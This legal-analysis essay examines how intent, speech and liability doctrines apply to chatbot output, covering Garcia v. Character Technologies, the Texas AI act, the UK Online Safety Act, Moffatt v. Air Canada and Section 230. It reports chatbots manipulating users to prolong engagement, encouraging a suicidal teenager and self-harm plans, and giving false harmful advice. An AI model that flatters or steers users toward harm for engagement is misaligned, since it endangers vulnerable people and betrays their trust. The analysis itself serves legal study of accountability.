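Suppose the companion chatbot values only minutes of conversation. The encouraging reply brings 30 more minutes on average, while urging the man to call a helpline brings 10. If the chatbot were certain to get the 30 minutes either way, the helpline reply would be just as good, so the chatbot intended to prolong the conversation. If the injury were certain either way, the helpline reply would still bring only 10 minutes, so the injury was a side effect the chatbot did not intend.

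That answer seems right, but it doesn't help a prosecutor, because wanting someone to keep talking is not the intent the crime requires. To use the definition, one must also know what the agent values, and a language model's values aren't listed anywhere. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition in 2024 and showed how to infer a language model's intentions from its behaviour. A developer could run such tests, but the injured man would need experts and access to the version of the model he had used, which the company may since have replaced.

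### What the developer wanted

Texas avoids the puzzle by basing liability on what people intend. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm somebody else or commit a crime. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce this rule, has to prove what the developer or deployer was trying to do, but doesn't have to prove that the chatbot wanted anything.

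Hardly any company wants its users to injure themselves. The Texas rule would cover a man who built a bot to push strangers towards suicide, but it would probably not cover most of the companies that families are suing, because they are accused of seeking engagement and accepting the danger.

The attorney general could argue for a broader reading of "aims". Gervais and Nay suggest that when a manufacturer deliberately designs a product to make people rely on it, that choice can substitute for proof that it meant harm. This replaces one intention with another, as a court would if it treated the chatbot's 30 minutes as a purpose of causing injury. The company meant its users to keep talking, but it doesn't follow that it meant them to get hurt. A legislature may decide that designing for dependence is wrong in itself, and it would do better to say so than to call it an aim of encouraging self-harm.

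### What the company knew

A company that never wanted an injury may still have known that one was likely. Gervais and Nay think recklessness is a promising basis for criminal liability. They would look at the decision to release the system rather than the moment it produced the reply. Executives who knew the system was dangerous and released it without adequate safeguards could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. This approach has the advantage of judging people for choices they made.

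Much then depends on how specific the knowledge must be. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social-media companies, arguing that they had aided the attack because they knew the Islamic State used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had no closer connection to the attack. Knowing that a model occasionally encourages self-harm is similarly general. Although the sister's complaint in March concerned a different user, it is better evidence because it described the same fault.

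According to Kalish, Nippon Life alleges more specifically that OpenAI was aware of Dela Torre's own chats through a programme that monitors conversations. But if software flagged the chats and no employee looked at the flag, OpenAI "knew" about them only in the sense that ChatGPT "intended" its advice. A court might fairly treat the unread flag like an unopened letter in the company's post room. It would then be imputing a state of mind, as New York's S7263 does when it deems operators to know that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession.

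The main objection to relying on knowledge is that it can reward ignorance. A company that tests its model for dangerous replies creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that never tests does not. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it, but this doesn't cover a company that never thought of testing. The Texas Act has a defence for companies that discover a violation through their own testing. A knowledge rule would probably need a similar defence, limited to companies that try to fix what they find.

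### Judging conduct instead of minds

A court could also stop looking for a state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose an objective standard. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a person, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and implemented the AI acted reasonably. Where the law already applies negligence, strict liability or the higher duty of a fiduciary (someone, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first), they would apply the same rule to AI. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

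Defamation is one of their two main examples. They reject the comparison between a language model and a careless journalist, because a model doesn't research a story before publishing it. Like Brown, they compare the model to a defectively designed product. They would require sensible training data and testing, which Brown also stresses, along with filters and regular updates as problems appeared. The ordinary rules would still apply to human users. Someone who designed a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, would be acting with actual malice.

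Ayres and Balkin justify this by asking why the law ever requires a guilty mind. For speech, they point to the concern in *Counterman* about deterring people from lawful speech. A chatbot has no liberty to lose, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't deter it from speaking. On this view, the reason for the protection doesn't apply when the speaker isn't human.

However, companies do respond to the fear of lawsuits, and they decide what their chatbots may discuss. Ayres and Balkin expect critics to appeal to the rights of listeners, and they reply that the law doesn't excuse a deliberate libel just because people want to hear it. That is true, but cases without deliberate libel are harder. The block on Brian Hood's name showed how a chatbot's safeguards against libel can keep accurate information from readers. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a jury may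 later decide that a careful company would have blocked more.

Ayres and Balkin also suggest that, where necessary, the law should presume that an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This is much harsher than requiring reasonable care, because it can treat a foreseeable accident as a deliberate wrong. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell the jury in a homicide trial that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his acts. Prosecutors who presumed a chatbot's intent and then attributed it to the company's managers would make a similar presumption in two steps.

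### Britain's assumed controller

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many websites and apps to deal with illegal content. Whether a post is illegal often depends on what its author meant, and moderators can't ask every author. Under section 192, a service must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that all the elements of an offence are present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. If a bot generated the content, the service applies these tests to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or to the actual controller if the service knows who that is.

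This comes close to writing the human-speaker test into a statute. It works well for simple bots. If an account sends the same threat to 500 people, somebody presumably set it up to do that, and a moderator can infer that person's intent from the threat. It also fits the regulator's general approach. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, AI-generated material that users share on a social network falls under the Act "in the same way as content generated by humans".

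Section 192 is harder to apply to a companion chatbot because it doesn't specify who controls a conversation, and the moderator must infer the controller's state of mind. If the controller is the man who typed the prompts and planned to injure himself, the result is absurd, since the offence consists of encouraging another person. If the controller is the company, the moderator must imagine somebody there who sent the reply and meant it, although no such person exists.

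The problem has been partly hidden because the Act doesn't cover some standalone chatbots, as Ofcom found with Grok. According to the DCMS notice *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), these chatbots generate their own answers without searching the live internet and don't let users share them.

On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords discussed this gap while debating a government amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers bring chatbots under the Act by regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a complaint that the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so there is "no perpetrator to pursue" when one entraps a child. It also records a demand that ministers use the new power to deal with section 192, and that the regulations remove any need to prove human intent for AI-generated content.

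The Lords went further the same day and voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*). The government preferred regulation, and MPs rejected the proposed crime on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). In the Commons debate that day, the minister Sarah Jones said that general-purpose chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament).

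The bill became law on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use its new power. It runs until 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Companies that fall under the Act risk fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the wording of the regulations will matter. If ministers extend the present test to private conversations, Ofcom will have to decide who controls a conversation. If they drop the need for intent, Britain will move much closer to Ayres and Balkin's position.

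### One reply, five verdicts

The table applies each approach to the reply that called the man's plan brave.

| Approach | Whose state of mind counts | Likely verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The chatbot's, inferred from its conduct | No intent to encourage injury, since one reply shows little persistence | He kept changing his mind, and the chatbot kept steering him back to the plan |
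| Developer's purpose | The developer's or deployer's | No violation of the Texas Act | Documents show that somebody designed the chatbot to encourage self-harm |
| Company's knowledge | That of the people who ran the company | Possibly reckless, because of the tests and the sister's complaint | The company had fixed the fault and had good evidence that the fix worked |
| Objective standard | Nobody's | Negligent, if a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the reply | No reasonable safeguard would have prevented it |
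| Assumed controller | An imagined person's | Probably illegal content, if the Act covers the chatbot and the company counts as controller | The user counts as controller |

Unlike the other verdicts, an illegal-content verdict under section 192 determines what content a service has to deal with. It requires much weaker evidence than a criminal court would need, and it does not convict anyone of encouraging self-harm.

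The human-speaker test becomes too harsh if courts invent a guilty mind for the chatbot. Suppose the man had written only that he was finally going to do it on Friday, and the chatbot had called him brave because his earlier messages were about resigning from his job. A friend who misunderstood him in the same way would have committed no crime, but a court that presumed intent because an injury was foreseeable would find the chatbot's reply unlawful.

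The test cannot work if it requires a real guilty mind. A chatbot could threaten a woman or encourage a man to injure himself, and its output would always pass because nobody meant it. The company would also face less legal risk using the chatbot than employing a person, which is what supporters of the test most want to prevent.

An objective standard avoids both results, but it turns the test into ordinary negligence. The court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, instead of whether a person who said the same words would have broken the law. The crime of encouraging self-harm would still matter, mainly as evidence that a careful company would try to prevent such replies. But the company could be liable for a reply that a thoughtless friend could have sent without committing that crime, and perhaps without owing damages.

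For compensation, that is probably the best available compromise. The man's hospital bill is the same whatever anyone intended, and the company is better placed than he is to prevent another such reply. Sunstein's separation of remedies helps here because neither an injunction nor compensation has to imply that anybody meant harm. Punishment needs more, and before convicting a person of a crime that requires intent or recklessness, a jury should have to find that someone actually had that state of mind. In this example, the prosecutor would learn more from what the company did after the sister's complaint in March than from the conversation itself.

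## Whose words are they?

A prosecutor who looks for recklessness among a company's managers is assuming that the company is responsible for what its chatbot wrote. That assumption is often fair, but it needs an argument, because nobody at the company chose the words. Suppose a man asks the chatbot on a garden centre's website whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs. The chatbot says yes, he sprays his lawn, and his dog falls seriously ill. Was the answer speech, whose speech was it, and who should pay the vet's bill?

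These questions can have different answers even when no AI is involved. They would hardly look separate if a shop assistant had given the reply, since she spoke, the words were hers, and she and her employer would be responsible for them if she was careless.

| Example | Is it speech? | Whose speech? | Who answers for it in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate reads out a speech that an aide wrote | Yes | The candidate's, though the aide chose the words | Mainly the candidate |
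| A newspaper prints a reader's libellous letter | Yes | The reader's | The reader and the newspaper |
| The same reader posts the letter on a social network | Yes | The reader's | Generally only the reader, because of Section 230 |
| A pilot's chart leaves out a mountain | Some courts treat the chart as a product | The chart-maker's, if anyone's | The chart-maker |
| The garden centre's chatbot recommends the weedkiller | Disputed | Disputed | Probably the garden centre, if it was careless |

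The newspaper and the social network carry the same letter, but only the newspaper shares the blame, so knowing who wrote something doesn't settle who is responsible for it. A court could likewise make the garden centre pay the vet without deciding whether a chatbot can speak.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

One of the first American rulings on whether chatbot output is speech came in a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounts the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

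Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys Targaryen, which told him it loved him and asked him to ignore other women. He also used a character described as a licensed therapist. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A human therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and asked Daenerys what it would say if he could "come home right now". The chatbot replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

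Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had employed both men before they started the company and rehired them in 2024. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, applied the human-speaker test to the sexual messages her son had received. She told a Senate subcommittee that if an adult had sent them to a child, "that adult would be in prison".

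The comparison is stronger for the sexual messages than for the last message. A woman who wrote "please do" to a boy who said he was coming home might have meant only that she wanted him to come home. If he had already told her about his suicidal thoughts, as Garcia says Sewell told the chatbot, she would have had good reason to understand him differently.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, because the output was speech that Character.AI's users had a right to receive. Judge Anne Conway accepted part of this argument on 21 May 2025. She held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, just as a seller can sometimes defend its customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21.

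But users have a right to receive the output as speech only if it is speech, and Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social-media moderation. Barrett reasoned that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a choice that people made. But if a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts, the model determines what is hateful, and Barrett asked whether any human being had made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the language model's decisions.

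She also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since strict product liability applies only to products. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so she divided the claims. Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". The defects included failing to check users' ages and designing characters to stutter and say "uhm" like people.

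Conway also let most of the other claims proceed. She held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk, which they could control, by releasing the app. She allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component maker and for knowingly helping Character Technologies. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

One surviving claim relied on a Florida law against a person "intentionally" simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Conway didn't identify who that person might be. In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman asks how the defendants could have had the required state of mind. If a man had typed the same messages, he would have been the person who simulated the activity, and he would have done so intentionally.

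Goldman also calls the division between the app and its ideas "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Lyons similarly argues that the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, however Garcia's lawyers labeled it. They have a point about the stutter, which is both a design feature and a way of speaking. They are less convincing about age checks, since a court can find out whether a company checked ages without reading any messages. Goldman replied that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks, so leaving them out can't be a defect. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for sexual material, which weakens that reply at least for sexual chats with a 14-year-old.

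The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. In late February, lawyers were still arguing over fees from the pending settlement, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

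No jury therefore heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. Conway might have changed her mind after hearing more argument, and other judges don't have to follow her. The order has still been influential. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) credits Garcia's suit with starting a wave of litigation.

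### Speech without a speaker

Conway's doubt is about the lack of a human author. The usual answer is that the First Amendment also protects readers. In an introduction reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson say they are inclined to protect AI output, partly because of the rights of the people who create the programs, but more because of the rights of users.

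*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is probably their best precedent on listening. The US Post Office held communist publications from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting them. The Supreme Court struck down the law requiring this because it burdened the addressees' rights, so it didn't matter whether a publisher in Peking had any. *Lamont* supports them more strongly than *Mandel*, the case of the Belgian Marxist, because the readers in *Lamont* won, but in both cases there was still a speaker with something to say.

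An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes that objection to the whole line of cases, all of which involved human speakers whose messages were kept from human audiences. The essay also cites a court that refused to apply the right to listen when the speakers were captive macaques, even though macaques communicate by sounds and gestures.

The comparison with monkeys is weak. People ask chatbots about tax, medicine and elections, and one of the main reasons to protect readers is to let them learn about such subjects. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* calls the search for a human speaker a "misguided side quest" and points out that the First Amendment already protects recipes, instruction manuals and drug prices.

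The argument from creators' rights is less convincing for general-purpose models. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' own expression. Developers don't write the rules by which a model chooses its words, can't reliably predict its answers, and would reject many of them. In one of his examples, a chatbot asked for its favourite number could give endless answers, few of which would be its programmers' favourite.

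The comparison with parents works less well when a company gives its chatbot something to say. If the garden centre tells its chatbot to recommend the centre's own compost, the recommendation is the centre's message, even though nobody there wrote the words.

Salib would give AI output some protection, but less than speech. He would treat it like listening, or like a loudspeaker, which governments may regulate more easily. His main reason is safety. Users can often trick a model into saying more than it should, so he argues that a law against chatbots explaining how to make nerve gas would have to cover less dangerous information too. It might have to include rat poison and tear gas, and courts would probably reject so broad a ban if the output were fully protected speech. That is a good reason to want weaker protection, but it isn't evidence that the output is not speech.

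The Knight essay borrows its own test from copyright. The US Copyright Office asks how much a person contributed to a work and how predictably the result followed from that contribution. The essay would protect an article that a journalist used AI to tighten, but not posts by a swarm of AI agents whose only instruction from a campaign worker was to attack certain politicians. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, drew the same parallel with copyright in a brief supporting Garcia.

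However, copyright law decides who gets a monopoly, whereas the First Amendment limits what a government may suppress. Nobody can own the copyright in a bare list of names and telephone numbers, but that doesn't mean a state may ban the list.

A rule that protects only human expression would also be hard to apply. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) imagines a law that requires labels on machine-written election posts but exempts the same posts if a person wrote or adopted them. A volunteer tells an agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still writing its own posts. No one can tell from the text whether she has adopted them, and software for detecting AI writing is unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 for low accuracy, and researchers have found that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers.

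Branum instead expects platforms to ask users to prove they are human. That would make anonymous speech harder without proving authorship, since a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's text. Anonymity is valuable to speakers with unpopular views, and the Supreme Court has protected it in several cases about leaflets.

Her argument is strong against a general rule for the internet. It matters much less in a suit like *Garcia*, because nobody doubts that a machine wrote Daenerys's messages. Branum accepts this and suggests that courts ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the burden is justified. That is better than deciding once and for all whether output is speech. The law that Sunstein imagines, which would stop AI from criticising the president, would burden readers severely, while a duty to check ages or to pay for a dog poisoned by careless advice would burden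 them much less.

European courts can take this approach more easily. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". The European Court of Human Rights said in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987) that the right to receive covers information that others wish or may be willing to impart, so this right also depends on a human speaker. But judges who weigh interests don't have to choose between full protection and none. The Munich court that ruled on Google's AI Overviews, for instance, protected algorithmic opinions less strongly because they were nobody's conviction.

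In 2013, Germany's highest civil court had already found that words no person wrote could be a statement. When people typed a businessman's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". An algorithm had derived the suggestions from other people's searches. The court held that users would infer a real connection between the man and those words, and that the suggestions were Google's own content. But it held Google responsible only if the company failed to take reasonable precautions, which generally meant acting once it knew of a violation.

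### Can a chatbot assert anything?

The autocomplete ruling depends on how people read a text, but Dan Burk doubts that readers' understanding is enough to make a text a statement. In *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024), he borrows the term "asemic" from art, where it describes marks that look like writing but have no fixed meaning. He argues that a language model doesn't intend to communicate anything, so any meaning in its text comes from the reader. If he is right, a chatbot that calls someone an embezzler hasn't made a statement about her in the way a neighbour would.

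The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. "The shop closes at five" means the same thing on a printed sign as it does when an assistant says it, but the assistant may also mean that she would like you to leave. Burk has a good case that chatbots lack the speaker's kind of meaning, but their sentences still have the first kind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words can refer to real things because the model learned them from people who used them that way. When the dog's owner read the false sentence saying that the weedkiller was safe, he understood what it meant.

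Asserting something may require more than producing a true or false sentence. On an account that goes back to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. Other people can ask for her reasons and hold it against her if she was wrong. On this account, a system that cannot take responsibility cannot assert anything, however fluent it is.

In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained for accuracy may meet the first condition, but they think today's models fail the second. A chatbot has nothing to lose when a customer scolds it, whereas a shop assistant will probably mind if he stops trusting her or complains about her.

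Developers do penalise models for false answers during training, but Butlin and Viebahn are concerned with sanctions from the people who receive the answers. A customer's thumbs-down rating is closer to what they have in mind if the developer later uses it for training, though the customer can't tell whether it had any effect.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller took a more generous view in 2020. They proposed that machines can make "quasi-assertions", which resemble human assertions but differ in important ways. For example, they wrote that machines are not playful, can't easily switch contexts and have no moral worth. Modern chatbots can be playful and switch contexts easily, but the difference in moral worth probably matters more to a court deciding whom to hold responsible.

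Butlin and Viebahn also consider cases in which an AI makes an assertion on someone's behalf, as a press officer does for a minister. This fits the garden centre well, because it put the chatbot on its website to answer customers. It can fairly treat the answer about the weedkiller as its own, explain it, withdraw it and pay for the damage. The
 idea fits Character.AI much less well, because nobody at the company was using Daenerys to tell Sewell that they loved him.

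### When there is no employee to blame

Employers normally pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. This rule, called vicarious liability, is strict, so a garden centre must pay for an assistant's careless advice even if it hired her carefully and trained her well. But the assistant must have done something wrong. If a manufacturer printed "safe for pets" on a bottle by mistake and she reasonably relied on it, she wasn't careless, and her employer isn't vicariously liable.

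A chatbot cannot commit a legal wrong, because only persons owe legal duties. The garden centre that replaces its assistant with software may therefore have no employee's wrong to answer for. American agency law doesn't help much. Under the American Law Institute's influential 2006 restatement of that law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and can't be an agent.

The human-speaker test can fill this gap. A court would ask whether an employee who said what the chatbot said would have committed a wrong and, if so, make the company pay. The garden centre would be liable whenever a careful assistant would have known not to recommend the weedkiller, no matter how thoroughly the centre had tested its software. This rule is demanding, but it already applies when a human assistant gives the advice.

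The comparison with an employee works best for carelessness. For wrongs that require intent or knowledge, the court would also have to invent the employee's state of mind. The comparison also assumes that the chatbot is doing an employee's job, which is true of a garden centre's chatbot but doubtful when a student uses a general-purpose model to draft an essay.

### Treating the output as the company's own statement

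Courts can avoid imagining an employee by attributing the statement to the company itself, as in the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt wanted to fly after his grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. He applied within that time, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

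Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal in British Columbia saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for all the information there. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt also had to show carelessness, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

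The ruling is sensible but narrow. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind courts, and Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released. An airline also knows its own refund policy and can easily check its chatbot's answers about it, while OpenAI can't check every answer ChatGPT gives about every airline.

Treating an AI's output as the company's statement establishes whose act it was but not what anyone knew. This approach therefore works best for wrongs that require only carelessness, as in *Moffatt*.

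### Asking whether the company took care

In a Chinese case reported in January 2026, a user asked an AI app about a university and received incorrect information about its campus. When he objected, the app generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there, but for only 9,999 yuan.

The court held that an AI is not a legal person and can't make a binding promise, and that its promise was not the developer's either. It classed the app as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. The court said a provider must take strict steps to prevent harmful or illegal content, but for ordinary mistakes it must take reasonable measures and need not guarantee accuracy. The developer had warned users about errors and used established techniques to reduce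 them, and the claim failed.

A human comparison largely reconciles this result with *Moffatt*, though the two seem opposed. An airline's telephone agent who misstates the refund rules is doing her job badly, and the airline may have to pay. An enquiry clerk who bets a caller 100,000 yuan that he is right has no authority to commit his employer, and no sensible caller would think he did. Moffatt also spent money because of what he read, while the Chinese court found no proof that the wrong answer had caused the user a loss.

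A fault rule avoids the question of whether a chatbot speaks, but the company usually holds the evidence of fault. The dog's owner would have to find out whether the garden centre tested its chatbot with questions about pesticides and whether earlier customers had complained. He is unlikely to do that over a vet's bill. Once he shows that the answer was wrong, courts could help by requiring the company to explain what precautions it took.

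### Product liability

Product-liability claims, which Conway partly allowed in *Garcia*, focus on the design rather than the speaker. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbots sue developers.

Although product liability is strict in principle, many American courts ask whether a safer design was available, which can require much the same evidence as a negligence claim. Product liability suits *Garcia* better than the weedkiller case because a court can examine the design of an app that lets a child have sexual conversations for months and compare it with alternatives, while a single wrong answer about a weedkiller may only show that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

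The old distinction between products and ideas also causes trouble. In 2021 the European Union's highest court considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

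A new EU directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. A European judge may therefore have to decide whether the sentence about the weedkiller is defective software or, like the horseradish advice, bad information, which the directive doesn't cover. There is a reasonable argument for liability because software generated the sentence. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including injury and damage to property, so it would not help someone whom a chatbot had called an embezzler.

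When a business uses a chatbot to answer customers, the simplest solution is to treat the answers as the business's own statements and ask whether the business took reasonable care. Product liability is more useful for a companion app, where the complaint is about how the company designed months of conversation and nobody at the company vouched for any particular sentence.

### Section 230

All of these approaches would fail if Section 230 protected the company. The 1996 statute forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". This is why the social network in the table isn't liable for the reader's letter.

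The protection depends on the word "another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a model composes a new sentence about a weedkiller, the company behind the model seems to be at least partly responsible for it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then used the answers to match them with housing, because the website had helped to create the allegedly unlawful content. A chatbot usually contributes much more to its answers than that website did.

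The lawyer Jess Miers, however, made a serious argument in 2023 that Section 230 should cover generative AI, because it responds to what users type and draws on text that other people wrote. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) gives her argument some support. Google's search results had joined fragments of a legal document, putting Colin O'Kroley's name next to words about indecency with a minor from an unrelated case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though its algorithm, not a human writer, had created the misleading impression.

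But every word in O'Kroley's search result came from the document, whereas a chatbot can invent the accusation. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley conclude that immunity may depend on technical details. A system that retrieves a web page and quotes it has a better claim to immunity than one that writes a fresh summary, and many chatbots do both in the same answer. According to Branum, no court had decided as of August 2026 whether the statute covers chatbot output.

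Companies that claim First Amendment protection can also weaken their defense under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court heard a case about a ten-year-old girl who died copying a dangerous stunt from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression under the First Amendment, they aren't information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. Plaintiffs could use the same reasoning against an AI company that claims its chatbot's answers as its own speech.

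Goldman suggests this kind of problem may explain the unusual defence in *Garcia*. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the output, so it could claim constitutional protection without saying who had published anything. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because the company claimed them as its trade secrets. The two positions are legally compatible, since owning the record of a conversation doesn't make a company the speaker, but the company was claiming control over the words without accepting that it had said them.

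If courts protect quotations but not generated text, developers will have a reason to build chatbots that quote more. That might reduce invented accusations, since users could check the source. But the rule would also give a developer immunity when its chatbot found a dangerous claim on an obscure website and repeated it word for word. A garden centre's assistant who read the same claim aloud to a customer without checking it could still be negligent.

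## Scale

A garden-centre assistant who repeats a false claim about a weedkiller may harm a few dogs before somebody corrects her, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake may harm thousands. The human-speaker test treats both answers the same because it covers only one speaker and one conversation. It therefore leaves out four effects of scale: the volume of conversations, the errors that copies of a model share, the hours a chatbot can spend with one user, and the company's knowledge of the overall risk.

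### Volume

Suppose a pharmacist talks to 40 customers a day, 250 days a year, and gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. That is about once a year, which is a good record. A chatbot with the same error rate gives dangerous advice 100,000 times in a billion conversations. Under the human-speaker test, each of those answers is as wrongful as the pharmacist's. That seems right for each patient, but the test gives a regulator no reason to worry more about the chatbot than about the pharmacist.

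The numbers for suicide are similar in size. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman had put weekly users at 800 million that month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of more than 900 million in February but no new rate. In early December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the number above 1.2 billion. The last column of the table assumes the rate has stayed the same.

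| Date | Weekly users | 0.15% of them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million |

These people showed signs of planning suicide, and ChatGPT may have helped many of them. But if it responded badly to one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,800 people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimate could change significantly because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

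Volume also produces coincidences. Barthold (2026) points out in *AI + 1A* that some people will kill themselves soon after using a chatbot because many people use chatbots and some people kill themselves. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 2,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on anyone. The true figure may be quite different, since users aren't a random sample of humanity. Still, a count of deaths among users is weak evidence of what ChatGPT caused, so families need evidence from the conversations.

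### Shared errors

Pharmacists usually misremember different things, so a patient who asks a second pharmacist will probably get the right answer. If each is wrong once in 10,000 times and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 100 million. Asking the same chatbot twice gives a patient much less protection, because every copy of a model runs on the same learned numbers. She may get the same wrong answer again, and other patients may get it too.

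Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so a bad answer may be a fluke that the next user never sees. If the 100,000 dangerous answers are scattered over thousands of subjects, the company has no single fault to fix, and an injured patient may struggle to show what it should have done differently. If they all tell people to stop the same epilepsy drug suddenly, most patients who ask about that drug may get bad advice, but one correction could protect all of them. The company is then in much the same position as a manufacturer with a contaminated batch of medicine, which the law expects to recall the batch. Someone who judges the answers one at a time can't tell whether the errors are isolated or share a cause.

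### Constant availability

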